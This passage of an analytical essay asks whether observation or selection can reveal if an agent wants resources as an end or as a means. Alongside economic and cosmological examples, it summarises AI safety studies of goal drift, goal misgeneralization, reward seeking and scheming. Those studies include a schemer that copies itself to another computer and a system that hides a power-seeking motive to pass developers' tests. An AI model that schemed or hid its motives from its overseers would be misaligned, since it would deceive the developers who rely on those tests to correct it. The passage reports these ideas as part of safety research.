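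Even where strategies converge, an observer may still learn something. Dybvig and Rogers (1997), in *Recovery of Preferences from Observed Wealth in a Single Realization*, showed that one record of an investor's wealth can reveal the investor's preferences about final consumption, provided the observer knows the probabilities of different returns and the investor can trade against every risk. Their simulations suggest that even five years of noisy monthly observations can be informative. But over a 500-year wait, an observer could detect a need for 50 units only if the noise were extremely small. And an observer who knew how much utility an agent gets from each final stock still couldn't tell from that whether the agent wants the stock as an end or as a means, because by the equivalence argument a terminal accumulator could have the same utility function as a builder.

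Long waits can also hide part of a mixed motive. Guasoni and colleagues found that a retirement fund manager who tries to serve all the fund's members tends to act for the least cautious ones. Similarly, an agent that keeps one store of resources for several ends might take risks that suit the end that calls for the least caution, and its choices would then reveal little about the others.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

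A builder may not plan as far ahead as its spending date. Planning for five centuries is hard, so it might plan 50 years at a time and aim for the largest store it can have at the end of each period. This may lose it little, since the best path is nearly the same for most goals. But until about year 950 it will act like a terminal accumulator that keeps moving its deadline.

This could spoil a devaluation test. Suppose the observer announces in year 500 that every quarry will flood for good in year 900. A far-sighted builder should immediately turn down any collector that won't return the energy used to build it before then. The short-sighted builder will ignore the news until about year 850, and the observer could conclude that this builder doesn't care about stone. A change that falls within the period the agent plans for would make a better test. To find out how long that period is, the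 observer could offer collectors that return nothing at first and then a great deal. An agent that accepts a wait of 40 years but refuses one of 60, however large the return, probably plans about 50 years ahead.

### An agent with no best date

So far the builder has had a start date. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a case with no best date. Someone who will live forever owns a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whenever the owner opens it, waiting a little longer would have been better, but never opening it would waste the wine.

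A builder that will live forever, and whose energy grows every year, has the same problem. If it compares building now with building next year, it will always wait, so it may never build anything. An observer could then watch it for a million years and be unable to tell it from a terminal accumulator. An intervention could still distinguish the two. If the builder became certain that energy would never again be useful for monuments, it would have no reason to gather more, even though it would never have built one anyway.

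The builder has a best date to build if it prefers earlier monuments and its percentage growth slows over time. Suppose it expands in all directions at a constant speed, so that its energy after t years is proportional to t³, and each unit of energy builds one metre. If it discounts later metres at a rate δ, it should build when t³ exp(−δt) is highest, which is after 3/δ years. A discount rate of 0.3% a year gives year 1000, and 0.1% gives year 3000. As the rate approaches zero, the best date gets later without limit, so two builders with the same goal and nearly the same patience may start thousands of years apart.

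The builder can also spend its energy a little at a time. If its store grows by 5% a year and it uses 1% of the store for building each year, the store still grows by about 4% a year and the monument grows without limit. Another plan would always do better eventually, but this builder avoids ending up with nothing. A sensible agent with no best date might build a little early on, or pick a date that seems good enough. The observer couldn't work out that date from the agent's goal.

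### Waiting for a colder universe

Some animals aestivate, which means they sleep through a hot season. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced alien civilisations might be doing something similar, which would explain why we see no sign of them. They would have expanded early, gathered enough raw material, and now be waiting for the universe to cool before using it.

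The physics of computing gives the reason to wait. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Computers can avoid many erasures, but they need some to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will become far colder as the universe expands, so each erasure will require less energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the same energy could eventually support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. At that rate, the mass of the Earth could support more computation in the far future than the mass of the observable universe could now.

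Unlike Pollock's wine, the energy should stop becoming more useful after about 1.4 trillion years, when the surroundings stop cooling. A civilisation might reasonably start using it after about 270 billion years, when temperature would no longer be the main source of errors. To wait that long, it would need patience, enough internal agreement to stop its members from starting early, and some way to keep others out. Sandberg and colleagues think patience may be the easy part, since a civilisation that can pause its own minds would experience hardly any delay.

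A waiting civilisation would use little energy, but it should try to prevent losses when doing so uses fewer resources than it saves. The hypothesis therefore predicts that observers might find unusually large clusters of galaxies, or something holding back the processes that scatter matter into the space between them. Either would be a sign of waiting, but not of wanting resources as a means, because a terminal accumulator that valued its stock of matter would prevent the same losses.

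What a civilisation chooses to save could also reveal which resources it needs. Very large stars can collapse into black holes, which lock up ordinary matter but may still provide energy. A civilisation that needed matter to build computers would therefore have more reason to stop such stars from forming than one that was short only of energy. Collisions between galaxies can scatter both ordinary matter and the invisible dark matter around them. Moving a galaxy out of the way might be worthwhile for a civilisation that could use dark matter for energy, but one that could use only ordinary matter would consume nearly everything it was trying to save. Such manoeuvres would be extremely bright, and astronomers have seen none, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that civilisations able to use dark matter for energy are probably absent from the regions surveyed.

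#### The reply

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait yet. The aestivation hypothesis assumes that a computer has to release its disorder, or entropy, into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold body. Each bit of order used this way erases one bit of error, whatever the background temperature, so waiting for the background to cool doesn't make the order more useful.

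On this account, a civilisation gains from waiting only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within that matter. It could then gain a lot. If it has a store at 300 degrees above absolute zero, and its surroundings are at 3 degrees and falling, then by the formula in the comment, waiting until the surroundings reach 0.003 degrees would allow about a thousand times as many erasures as using the temperature difference between them now. But a civilisation that still has stars to exploit is far from that stage.

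Bennett and colleagues point out that all of this applies equally to civilisations with goals other than computing, such as one that wants to move matter into particular shapes for an art project the size of a galaxy. The monument-builder wants something close to this. Cooling gives such a civilisation a further reason to gather matter, even matter with no useful energy left, because it could build containers that trap radiation and use later temperature differences.

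The objection seems strong, because the original argument depends on the assumption it rejects. Bennett and colleagues add that a more realistic model of the universe might remove even the late reason to wait. The disagreement shows how hard it is to predict from an agent's goal when it will spend its resources. Someone who accepted the original argument would think that a civilisation running huge computations today cared little about computing in the long run, but if the objection is right, that civilisation may be wasting nothing.

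### What trading agents do at the switch

Researchers can watch an AI agent switch from gathering resources to pursuing its final goal within a few hours. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, partly to look for early signs of intrinsification. They put four language models in charge of investments at an imaginary fund. The models' final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but they first had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion, which the instructions said would let it make large environmental investments. Once the fund reached that size, the models had to put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones.

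The models had to check the fund's size themselves and notice when it passed the threshold. The researchers had set this to happen after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 simulated quarters, but the models could think that their own trades had caused it. By then, more than 95% of each model's investments were in profitable, high-emission companies. The test covered the next ten quarters, with 20 runs for each condition. In some runs, investors and colleagues sent messages arguing for profits.

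Two scores measured goal drift, or departure from the final goal. Each compared the model's behavior with its behavior in a run where it pursued low emissions from the start.

- Drift through action is the fall in the share of available money that the model puts into low-emission stocks. If the share is 80% in the comparison run and 60% after the profit phase, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that is still in high-emission stocks.

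Both drift scores run from 0 to 1. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without messages urging it to seek profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after the longest profit phases. Drift through inaction was consistently higher than drift through action across models and conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks when there were no messages, but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

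This doesn't look much like a new desire for profit. In the simulation, high-emission stocks typically grew by around 8% to 11% a quarter and low-emission stocks by less than 2%. A model that had come to want profit for its own sake should have kept the stocks it already held and also put its new money into the faster-growing ones. After year 1000, an observer could likewise compare what the monument-builder does with new energy and what it does with its old stores.

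#### Copying the past

Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They changed parts of the record that the models could see and measured the drift again.

| Change to the profit phase | Result |
|---|---|
| One repeated symbol replaced the whole record, at the same length | Drift was much lower for nearly every model |
| Random text replaced the model's own replies and trades | Drift rose with the number of random replies |
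| The record disappeared, but the investments stayed | Drift did not grow with the length of the phase |
| The model continued from another model's record | GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and Claude drifted more after GPT-4o mini's |

The first result suggests that models don't drift just because their instructions are a long way back, and the third suggests that they don't drift just because they have more investments to manage. The second is consistent with copying as a cause of drift, because a model that imitates random text can't trade properly. In three of the models, drift through inaction in this test was strongly correlated with drift in the original experiment. But each correlation used only five data points and most were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Most differences in the last test were not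 significant either.

These tests don't rule out a change of goal. The models got no further training during the simulation, so a goal picked up in the profit phase could exist only through the record. Deleting the record would remove such a goal along with any habit.

The models' own statements are the best evidence that their goals changed. When the researchers asked them at the end what goal they were following, models that had drifted more were also more likely to give the wrong answer. In runs without messages urging profit, the wrong answer was nearly always a mixture of profits and low emissions. Only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone. But a model can also give a wrong answer by reading its past trades and describing the goal they seem to serve, as an outside observer would. In at least one run, stating the goal led GPT-4o to notice that it still had high-emission stocks and to recommend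 selling them, so keeping them looks more like an oversight than a new desire.

#### Newer models and reversed roles

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed the roles of the two goals. The models first cut emissions until the fund was below a set limit, then had to maximise profits. After 32 quarters of cutting emissions, the newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, and most drifted little in the final ten quarters. The exceptions were Qwen3-235B and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of which reasoned at length before acting.

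The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had completed the 32 quarters and then ten more, in which it should already have been pursuing profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old low-emission ones.

After the reversal, failing to sell meant losing profit. Models kept the wrong stocks both when profit was the means and when it was the end, so a desire for profit can't explain both results. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and described two of its stocks as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell. Unclear instructions may explain some of these failures. In a related test, adding a sentence saying that the budget included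 existing investments almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's drift.

The record's effect also depends on the task. The researchers ran a similar experiment in which models ordered patients in an imaginary emergency room, first by medical need and then by whether they had insurance. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, all but Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered fully. The paper suggests that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

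The researchers could test more directly whether the model has come to want profit or is only repeating its earlier trades. After the switch from profits to low emissions, they could offer it a profitable, high-emission investment of a kind that never appeared in the profit phase. A model that wants profit should buy it, while one that is only repeating trades should have no particular tendency to.

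## Whether selection can see a difference in motive

An offer like this tests one agent at a time. The second question from year 500 is whether competition among many agents over a long period could leave mostly monument-builders or mostly agents that want energy as an end.

Selection here means any process that makes some agents or traits more common, or gives them more resources, because of the results of what agents do. It includes survival, growth in an agent's share of all resources, the copying of animals, firms or software, and the training of AI systems, which strengthens whatever in the system produced high-scoring behaviour. All these processes work through behaviour, so if the builder and the terminal accumulator build the same collectors and post the same guards, a raid or a dark winter will do them the same damage, whatever each wants its energy for. Selection therefore can't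 directly favour either of two motives that always lead to the same acts. One can become more common only by luck or through a link with some other trait.

Selection can favour one kind of agent over the other only if they behave differently and the difference changes how many resources they end up with or how many copies they leave. In the earlier pair of bets on a cheap building technique, the builder preferred the bet that paid out if the technique arrived, while the terminal accumulator was indifferent. But if the technique has an even chance of arriving, both bets bring in the same energy on average, so agents that choose the first gain no lasting advantage in energy over agents that choose the second.

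### How small differences add up

Suppose two agents' holdings grow at continuous rates that differ by d. Over t years, the ratio of their holdings changes by a factor of exp(dt). If d is 0.1% a year, the ratio changes about 22,000-fold in 10,000 years. If d is zero, only chance changes the ratio.

Selection can separate the two motives even if they rarely produce different behaviour. Suppose they diverge in one round out of a thousand, and the agent with the worse motive for that round loses a tenth of its holdings. Each loss multiplies its holdings by 0.9, so about 66 losses, or about 66,000 rounds, would shift the ratio between the two agents' holdings a thousandfold. An observer who watched only the first thousand rounds would have a 37% chance of seeing no divergence at all.

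Luck can outweigh an advantage this small. Suppose luck, such as storms that hit one agent and miss the other, changes the ratio by about 20% a year in either direction. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so their net effect grows with the square root of time, while a steady advantage grows in proportion to time. Over 10,000 years, an advantage of 0.1% a year adds 10 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, but the standard deviation from luck is 20, so the agent with the better growth rate still has a 31% chance of being behind. The advantage equals one standard deviation of luck after (0.2/0.001)² years, or 40,000 years. If luck changed the ratio by only 1% a year, this would take a century.

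If neither agent has an advantage, the larger amount of luck gives a 50% chance that one will have at least 700,000 times as many resources as the other after 10,000 years. Finding many rich monument-builders would therefore be weak evidence that wanting monuments helped them get rich.

The number of competitors matters too when selection works by copying. Suppose one agent in a population has a new trait that gives it 0.1% more copies per generation. By a standard formula from population genetics, the trait has about a 1.1% chance of taking over a population of 100, barely more than the 1% chance of a trait with no effect. In a population of 10,000 its chance is 0.2%, twenty times that of a trait with no effect. Small advantages count for more in large populations because random differences in the number of copies matter less there.

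### What markets select

How fast an agent's holdings grow depends partly on how it bets, and the bet with the highest average return may be bad for growth. Suppose an agent can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins with probability 0.6, staking the same share of its holdings each time. The table shows what happens to 1 unit of energy over 100 bets.

| Share staked | Growth rate per bet | Units after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all outcomes |
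|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 38% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 0.03 | 13,800 |

The averages at the bottom come from rare, very long runs of luck. An agent that stakes half its holdings usually loses nearly everything. Holdings grow fastest at a stake of 20%, which is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. This is called the Kelly bet, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. It gives the highest average logarithm of holdings, and over enough bets it is almost certain to overtake any other fixed share.

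In the casino described earlier, a terminal accumulator with utility √w and a builder that can make √w monuments from w units both stake 38% of their wealth on each bet. After 1,000 bets, a Kelly bettor facing the same wins and losses will typically have about 190 million times as much as either of them. Selection would nearly eliminate both, but they would have the same amount.

Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and Market Behavior*, worked out which investors come to hold the wealth in a market. In the simplest case, each investor saves a share of its wealth every period and divides its savings among assets, each of which pays out in only one possible state of the world. Suppose years are either sunny or cloudy. Investor A saves a share δ(A) and puts a fraction α(A) of its savings into the asset that pays in sunny years, while investor B saves δ(B) and puts in α(B). After a sunny year,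 the ratio of A's wealth to B's has changed by a factor of

δ(A)·α(A) / (δ(B)·α(B))

The asset's price doesn't appear in the formula because both investors pay it. After a cloudy year, the same formula holds with the fractions they put into the other asset.

If A and B make the same bets, but A saves 99% and B saves 98%, A gains on B by about 1% a year. Now suppose 60% of years are sunny, and A bets 60% of its savings on sun and the rest against it, while B bets 70% on sun and the rest against it. If they save equally, A gains on B by about 2.3% a year, because the best division over many years matches the true probabilities, as in Kelly betting. If A saves 96%, B can make up for its worse bets by saving about 98.2%.

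The formula does not include an investor's reasons. Investor A might save because it loves having money, because it is planning a monument, or because its parents taught it to. Blume and Easley found that being rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for an investment rule to survive. An investor with accurate beliefs can lose out if its tastes lead it away from the bets that make wealth grow. The market can favour a motive only if that motive leads to different saving or different bets.

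### Motives that spread by association

A motive may become more common even if it has no effect on growth. Suppose builders and terminal accumulators each hold half of all energy, and the builders happen to live where there is more sun. The builders' holdings grow by 6% a year and the accumulators' by 4%. After a year the builders' share has risen from 50% to about 50.5%, and it will keep rising, although their desire for monuments did not cause the increase.

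The Price equation, which George Price introduced to evolutionary biology in 1970, describes this kind of change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for the training of AI models. Let s be how much of a trait each member of a population has, and let ω be the factor by which training or selection changes that member's share of the population. If members keep the same traits from one round to the next, the average level of the trait changes by

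ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if members with more of the trait tend to gain share, whether or not the trait caused the gain. For the builders, the covariance is 0.5 percentage points in the first year. In language-model training, the members of the population are the possible responses to each prompt, and training changes how likely the model is to give each one.

Soubki and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Training rewarded only the quality of a response, but some responses also had a trait that the researchers had linked to quality. The trait became more common when it was linked to good responses and less common when it was linked to bad ones, but it couldn't change if no response had it.

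They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in testing. Training had preserved hint-following because it coincided with correct answers, which earned rewards.

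Following a hint is a visible act, so this experiment doesn't show a hidden motive spreading. But the equation applies to anything a researcher can score, and a motive could spread in the same way. If the AI systems that learn fastest also want resources as an end, selecting for fast learning will make that motive more common. Testing whether the motive itself helped would require comparing agents that differ only in motive.

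### How often training has to expose a motive

Competition can remove a motive that leads to worse behaviour only if the worse behaviour shows up often enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how often it has to show up in training. Goal misgeneralization is when a trained agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. That goal is often a proxy, something that went along with the intended goal in training. In the maze game that Langosco and colleagues used, for example, collecting keys went along with opening chests.

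The definitions concern levels, which are particular versions of an environment, such as one layout of a maze. Let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward for the true goal that a policy π earns in level θ, with later rewards discounted.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy in that level is also best for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has a V more than C below the highest possible V in that level.

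The definitions treat the two goals differently because training rewards only the true goal. An agent that hoards keys can lose reward in a maze with few chests and many keys, but no maze penalises an agent for caring too little about keys it doesn't need. Training on a non-distinguishing level does not select against the proxy, however long it continues.

#### Why rare levels may not be enough

Real training stops at a policy that is good enough rather than perfect. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and training can end at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best. If α is no bigger than ε, training may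 end at that policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a fraction β of the levels such a policy meets after training are C-distinguishing, its average score can fall short of the best possible by more than βC. Suppose 2% of training levels expose the proxy, and training stops within 3% of the best score. If 90% of later levels expose the proxy, and C is 0.5, the agent could lose more than 0.45 out of a possible 1. The theorem shows only that training can end this way. How the system learns determines which of the nearly best policies training finds.

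The experiments used three games in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze. In each game, the researchers varied the share of training mazes that exposed the proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no such mazes and with only such mazes. They tested the trained agents on 256 mazes that exposed the proxy. In Keys and Chests, these mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, while the usual mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. Ordinary training drew mazes at random from the mixture.

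| Game | True goal | Proxy | Share of exposing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary mazes, but on the exposing mazes they did better at the proxy than at the true goal. An agent could train on thousands of mazes with surplus keys and still learn to hoard keys. In Cheese on a Dish, training for much longer helped only slightly.

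The thresholds depend on the game and the learning method, so the 10% figure does not apply in general. A process that ran far longer and could use tiny differences in performance might remove the hoarding with fewer mazes that expose it. In the earlier arithmetic, a difference that appeared in one round out of a thousand eventually had a large effect because the process continued even after the agents were doing well enough.

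#### Choosing levels that hurt the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary, a program that chooses training levels to maximise the agent's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score in a level. If a key-hoarder loses half the possible reward in an exposing maze, and 1% of mazes are exposing, hoarding lowers its average score by only 0.5%. An adversary that presents only exposing mazes raises the loss to 50%, so training selects strongly against hoarding.

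A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret provably also scores within ε of the best possible on the true goal, under any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can choose the worst of all possible levels and that the reward in those levels correctly reflects the true goal.

The two methods they tested are less powerful than this ideal adversary. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and presents them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored mazes. To estimate regret, both need to know how well an agent could have done. The researchers either computed the best possible score exactly or used the highest score the agent had reached in that maze.

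In most cases the adversaries presented mazes that exposed the proxy far more often than ordinary training did, and agents learned the true goal with a smaller share of these mazes in the original mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, all the adversarial methods succeeded at a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact scores was robust in all three games, even at a share of one in 100,000.

But in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's own highest scores to estimate how much the agent was missing. Mazes with only three chests rarely produce a high score by chance, so the estimates for a hoarding agent were too low and ACCEL chose the wrong mazes. Replay also can't help if the mazes that would expose hoarding never appear, though a version of ACCEL that could create them by editing other mazes still prevented the problem.

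Competition outside training may resemble either method. If agents mostly face whatever situations happen to arise, a harmful motive that is rarely exposed can last a long time. A raider that searches for its rivals' weaknesses acts more like the adversary, because it will keep recreating the rare situation in which a rival's motive leads to a serious mistake.

### What decides between equally successful motives

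*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the motives that training might give an AI system. It describes the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. A motivation is a pattern that favours acts predicted to lead to some result. To predict whether training will strengthen a pattern, one identifies the acts it favours and traces their effects through a causal diagram to see how much they increase the pattern's influence on the system once the system is in use.

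For a coding system, passing tests might lead to a high reward, a high reward to influence in deployment, and that influence to long-term power and whatever that power can achieve. Mallen and Shlegeris find that several kinds of motivation do equally well in this simple picture.

- A fitness-seeker wants something close to selection itself as an end, such as reward or influence in deployment.
- A schemer wants something that comes later, such as paperclips, and seeks influence in deployment as a means to it.
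- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour training rewards, for example one for passing tests and another for pleasing users.

An influence-seeker and a schemer closely resemble the terminal accumulator and the monument-builder, respectively, but they seek influence instead of energy. Both do whatever earns them influence during training, though they may do very different things with it afterward.

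Some tests could separate them from other motives before then. For example, developers could credibly promise a high reward for an act that would make them less willing to deploy the system. A system that wants reward as an end should accept, while one that wants influence, whether as an end or as a means, should refuse. A schemer might also reveal itself by seeking power outside selection, such as by copying itself to another computer or making a deal with its developers. It would then be less successful in training than an influence-seeker, but only if such opportunities arose.

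When several motives perform equally well under selection, the probability that a system ends up with each one depends on how likely that motive was beforehand. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the chances of a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge were 20%, 10% and 70% before selection. If all three earn the same reward, selection does not change those chances, however long it runs.

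The starting odds could favour schemers, since far more possible goals would produce a schemer than a fitness-seeker: almost any long-term goal gives a reason to seek influence. But a schemer has to work out each time why influence helps its goal, so training that favours quick thinking may select for a system that skips that step. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe how a means could become an end. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except seek reward, the parts of it that would make it do something else go unused and may degrade. It would then want reward for its own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money.

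Things other than training also shape motives. An AI system might change what it wants by reflecting on it, and systems that talk to one another and remember what they learn could change one another's motives, as people do through culture. These influences could matter more than selection in training.

If motives can vary without changing the score, developers may be able to choose among them without giving up much. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motivations less than its actions, so a model might keep good values even in an environment that rewards bad behaviour. One way to influence motives is to tell a model during training that a certain trick is allowed. The model may then use the trick to follow instructions, so that the reward strengthens obedience instead of a desire for reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's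 Shortform*, warns that researchers can't yet tell in advance whether this will work. The instruction might instead strengthen the desire for reward and tie it to environments of that kind.

### What varied training favours

A trick that works perfectly in one environment may be useless in every other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

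Suppose a system gets 100,000 training attempts, divided evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a trick specific to one of them has up to 10,000 attempts in which to improve. With 1,000 environments, it has at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere can improve over all 100,000 attempts in either case, if what the system learns in one environment carries over to the others.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In each attempt, the simulated system either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to the environment. Both approaches can eventually earn the full reward, and each improves faster the more the system uses it. If reasoning about reward starts with an average advantage in skill and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, it comes to dominate when the environments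 are varied enough, even if it is rare at first. The essay acknowledges that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system that reasons about reward.

The toy model also shows how a tie can break even when both approaches can ultimately achieve the same results. The approach that the system happens to use more gets more practice, becomes better at earning reward, and so gets used even more. Selection might likewise favor neither of two motives at first, then come to favor one because it led to faster learning.

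Whether varied training favours wanting resources as ends or as means depends on how often, if ever, the added environments make the resource useless. *Physics of RL* counts a system as seeking reward whether it wants reward for its own sake or for something else, and notes that the same reasoning could apply to seeking power as a means. Varied training should therefore encourage agents to pursue whatever is useful in many environments, including resources. But variety can also include the mazes with surplus keys, where an agent that wants keys as an end does worse.

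The evidence that training makes models seek reward is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that a later version of o3 sided with the grader more than an earlier version did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, the failed replication doesn't overturn the original result, but reinforcement learning may not always have this effect.

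### When others can see the motive

If others can see an agent's motive, it can affect the agent's success without changing what the agent does. Suppose the neighbours can tell what each agent wants its energy for, and lend their spare collectors to monument-builders because they like monuments. The loans raise the builder's growth by 0.1% a year. The two agents would still make the same choices if they had the same options, but the ratio of the builder's holdings to the accumulator's grows by a factor of 22,000 over 10,000 years. If the neighbours disliked monuments, the accumulator would gain instead.

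*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studied how much it matters whether others can see an agent's preferences. In the model, agents meet in random pairs and play a game. Each agent's preferences determine how it plays, while a separate set of payoffs determines how many copies it leaves.

Suppose two agents can exchange energy by an old route or a new one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both use the new route, 2 if both use the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population where everyone uses the old route and nobody can see anyone else's preferences, an agent that tries the new route almost always gets nothing, so the old route persists. If agents can recognise one another's preferences, a new type can use the old route with everyone else and the new route with its own kind. When this type makes up 1% of the population, it gets 2.01 on average while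 the others get 2, so it spreads.

Dekel and colleagues proved that when preferences are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, which in this game means that everyone uses the new route. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could get a higher payoff by changing only its own action. Agents may then want different things, but selection leaves only preferences that make them behave as if they wanted the payoffs. Even a very small chance of seeing another agent's preferences can destabilise an inefficient outcome that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden.

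AI developers can sometimes select on motives in this way. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that developers test systems before deploying them, and may use interpretability to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If developers reject systems that appear to want power as an end, that motive becomes a disadvantage even if it never changed what a system did in training. But a system that hid the motive well enough would also pass the test, just as a terminal accumulator that convinced its neighbours it wanted to build monuments would also get the loans.

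## Which differences selection would act on

Unless others can see what an agent wants, competition can select for or against its motive only where the motive changes its behaviour. A builder might stop gathering once it has enough, take risks when close to a target, trade energy for stone, build early when raiders are coming, or spend its whole store in year 1000. Each of these looks like a disadvantage against a rival that never stops gathering, though a builder that looks far enough ahead can foresee the disadvantage and may be able to avoid it.

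### Copying a rival and spending later

Suppose the monument-builder competes with a terminal accumulator that gathers energy as fast as it can. If the builder uses energy on its monument in year 500, it can't invest that energy in growth, and it will have less to build with in year 1000. The builder therefore copies the accumulator's collectors, guards and alliances, and starts to build only when more gathering would add nothing to the monument. Until then both grow at the same rate, so selection doesn't favor either one.

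In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied this reasoning to people competing with AI systems that have different goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can later put it to many uses, as with money or energy.

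The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof works because both players have the same moves and the same aim. The builder and the accumulator have different aims, so the argument about them also requires patience, foresight, secure ownership, and successors that keep the goal.

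The builder has to be patient enough to leave its energy invested. If its energy grows by 1% a year and it discounts later monuments by 2% a year, it will build now and fall behind. Christiano argued in 2013 that the people who care most about the future will eventually have the most influence over it. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested this claim with the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows at its own rate of spread minus the population's average rate.

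In one of Crawford's examples, patient people whose values Christiano would share start as 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than short-sighted people. They make up 10% after five years and 60% after ten. Crawford then adds a second patient group, whose values Christiano would reject. It starts at 0.2% and spreads 80% faster than the short-sighted. The first group now peaks at just over 20% and then shrinks, while the second keeps growing. The rates are invented, and Crawford doubts that either patient group would always spread faster than the other. But the example shows that selection for patience doesn't determine which patient agents win. A terminal accumulator that cares about its stock in year 10,000 can be just as patient as a builder that plans to start then.

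The builder also needs enough foresight to recognise a good strategy. Wei Dai, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people could leave the planning to an AI system, asking it to acquire influence for them and keep them in control of that influence. A builder could likewise hire a better planner, but it would then depend on the planner's loyalty.

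Secure ownership matters most when the builder starts to spend. Suppose one unit of energy spent on defence can hold off ten units spent on attack. A builder with 100 units, facing a rival with 100, can put 90 into its monument and still defend the rest. If defence and attack are evenly matched, it can't safely spend anything, and it may have to keep gathering forever to protect a store it never uses.

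In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three conditions that could let people ignore competitive pressure, which are a strong advantage for defenders, a world government, and strong coordination between independent powers. Without any of them, Assadi thinks it is hard to see what would prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they could support larger populations and win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers who preferred their own way of life often couldn't keep the land they needed for it.

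Finally, the builder must still want monuments when it is time to build, and so must any copies or successors it has made.
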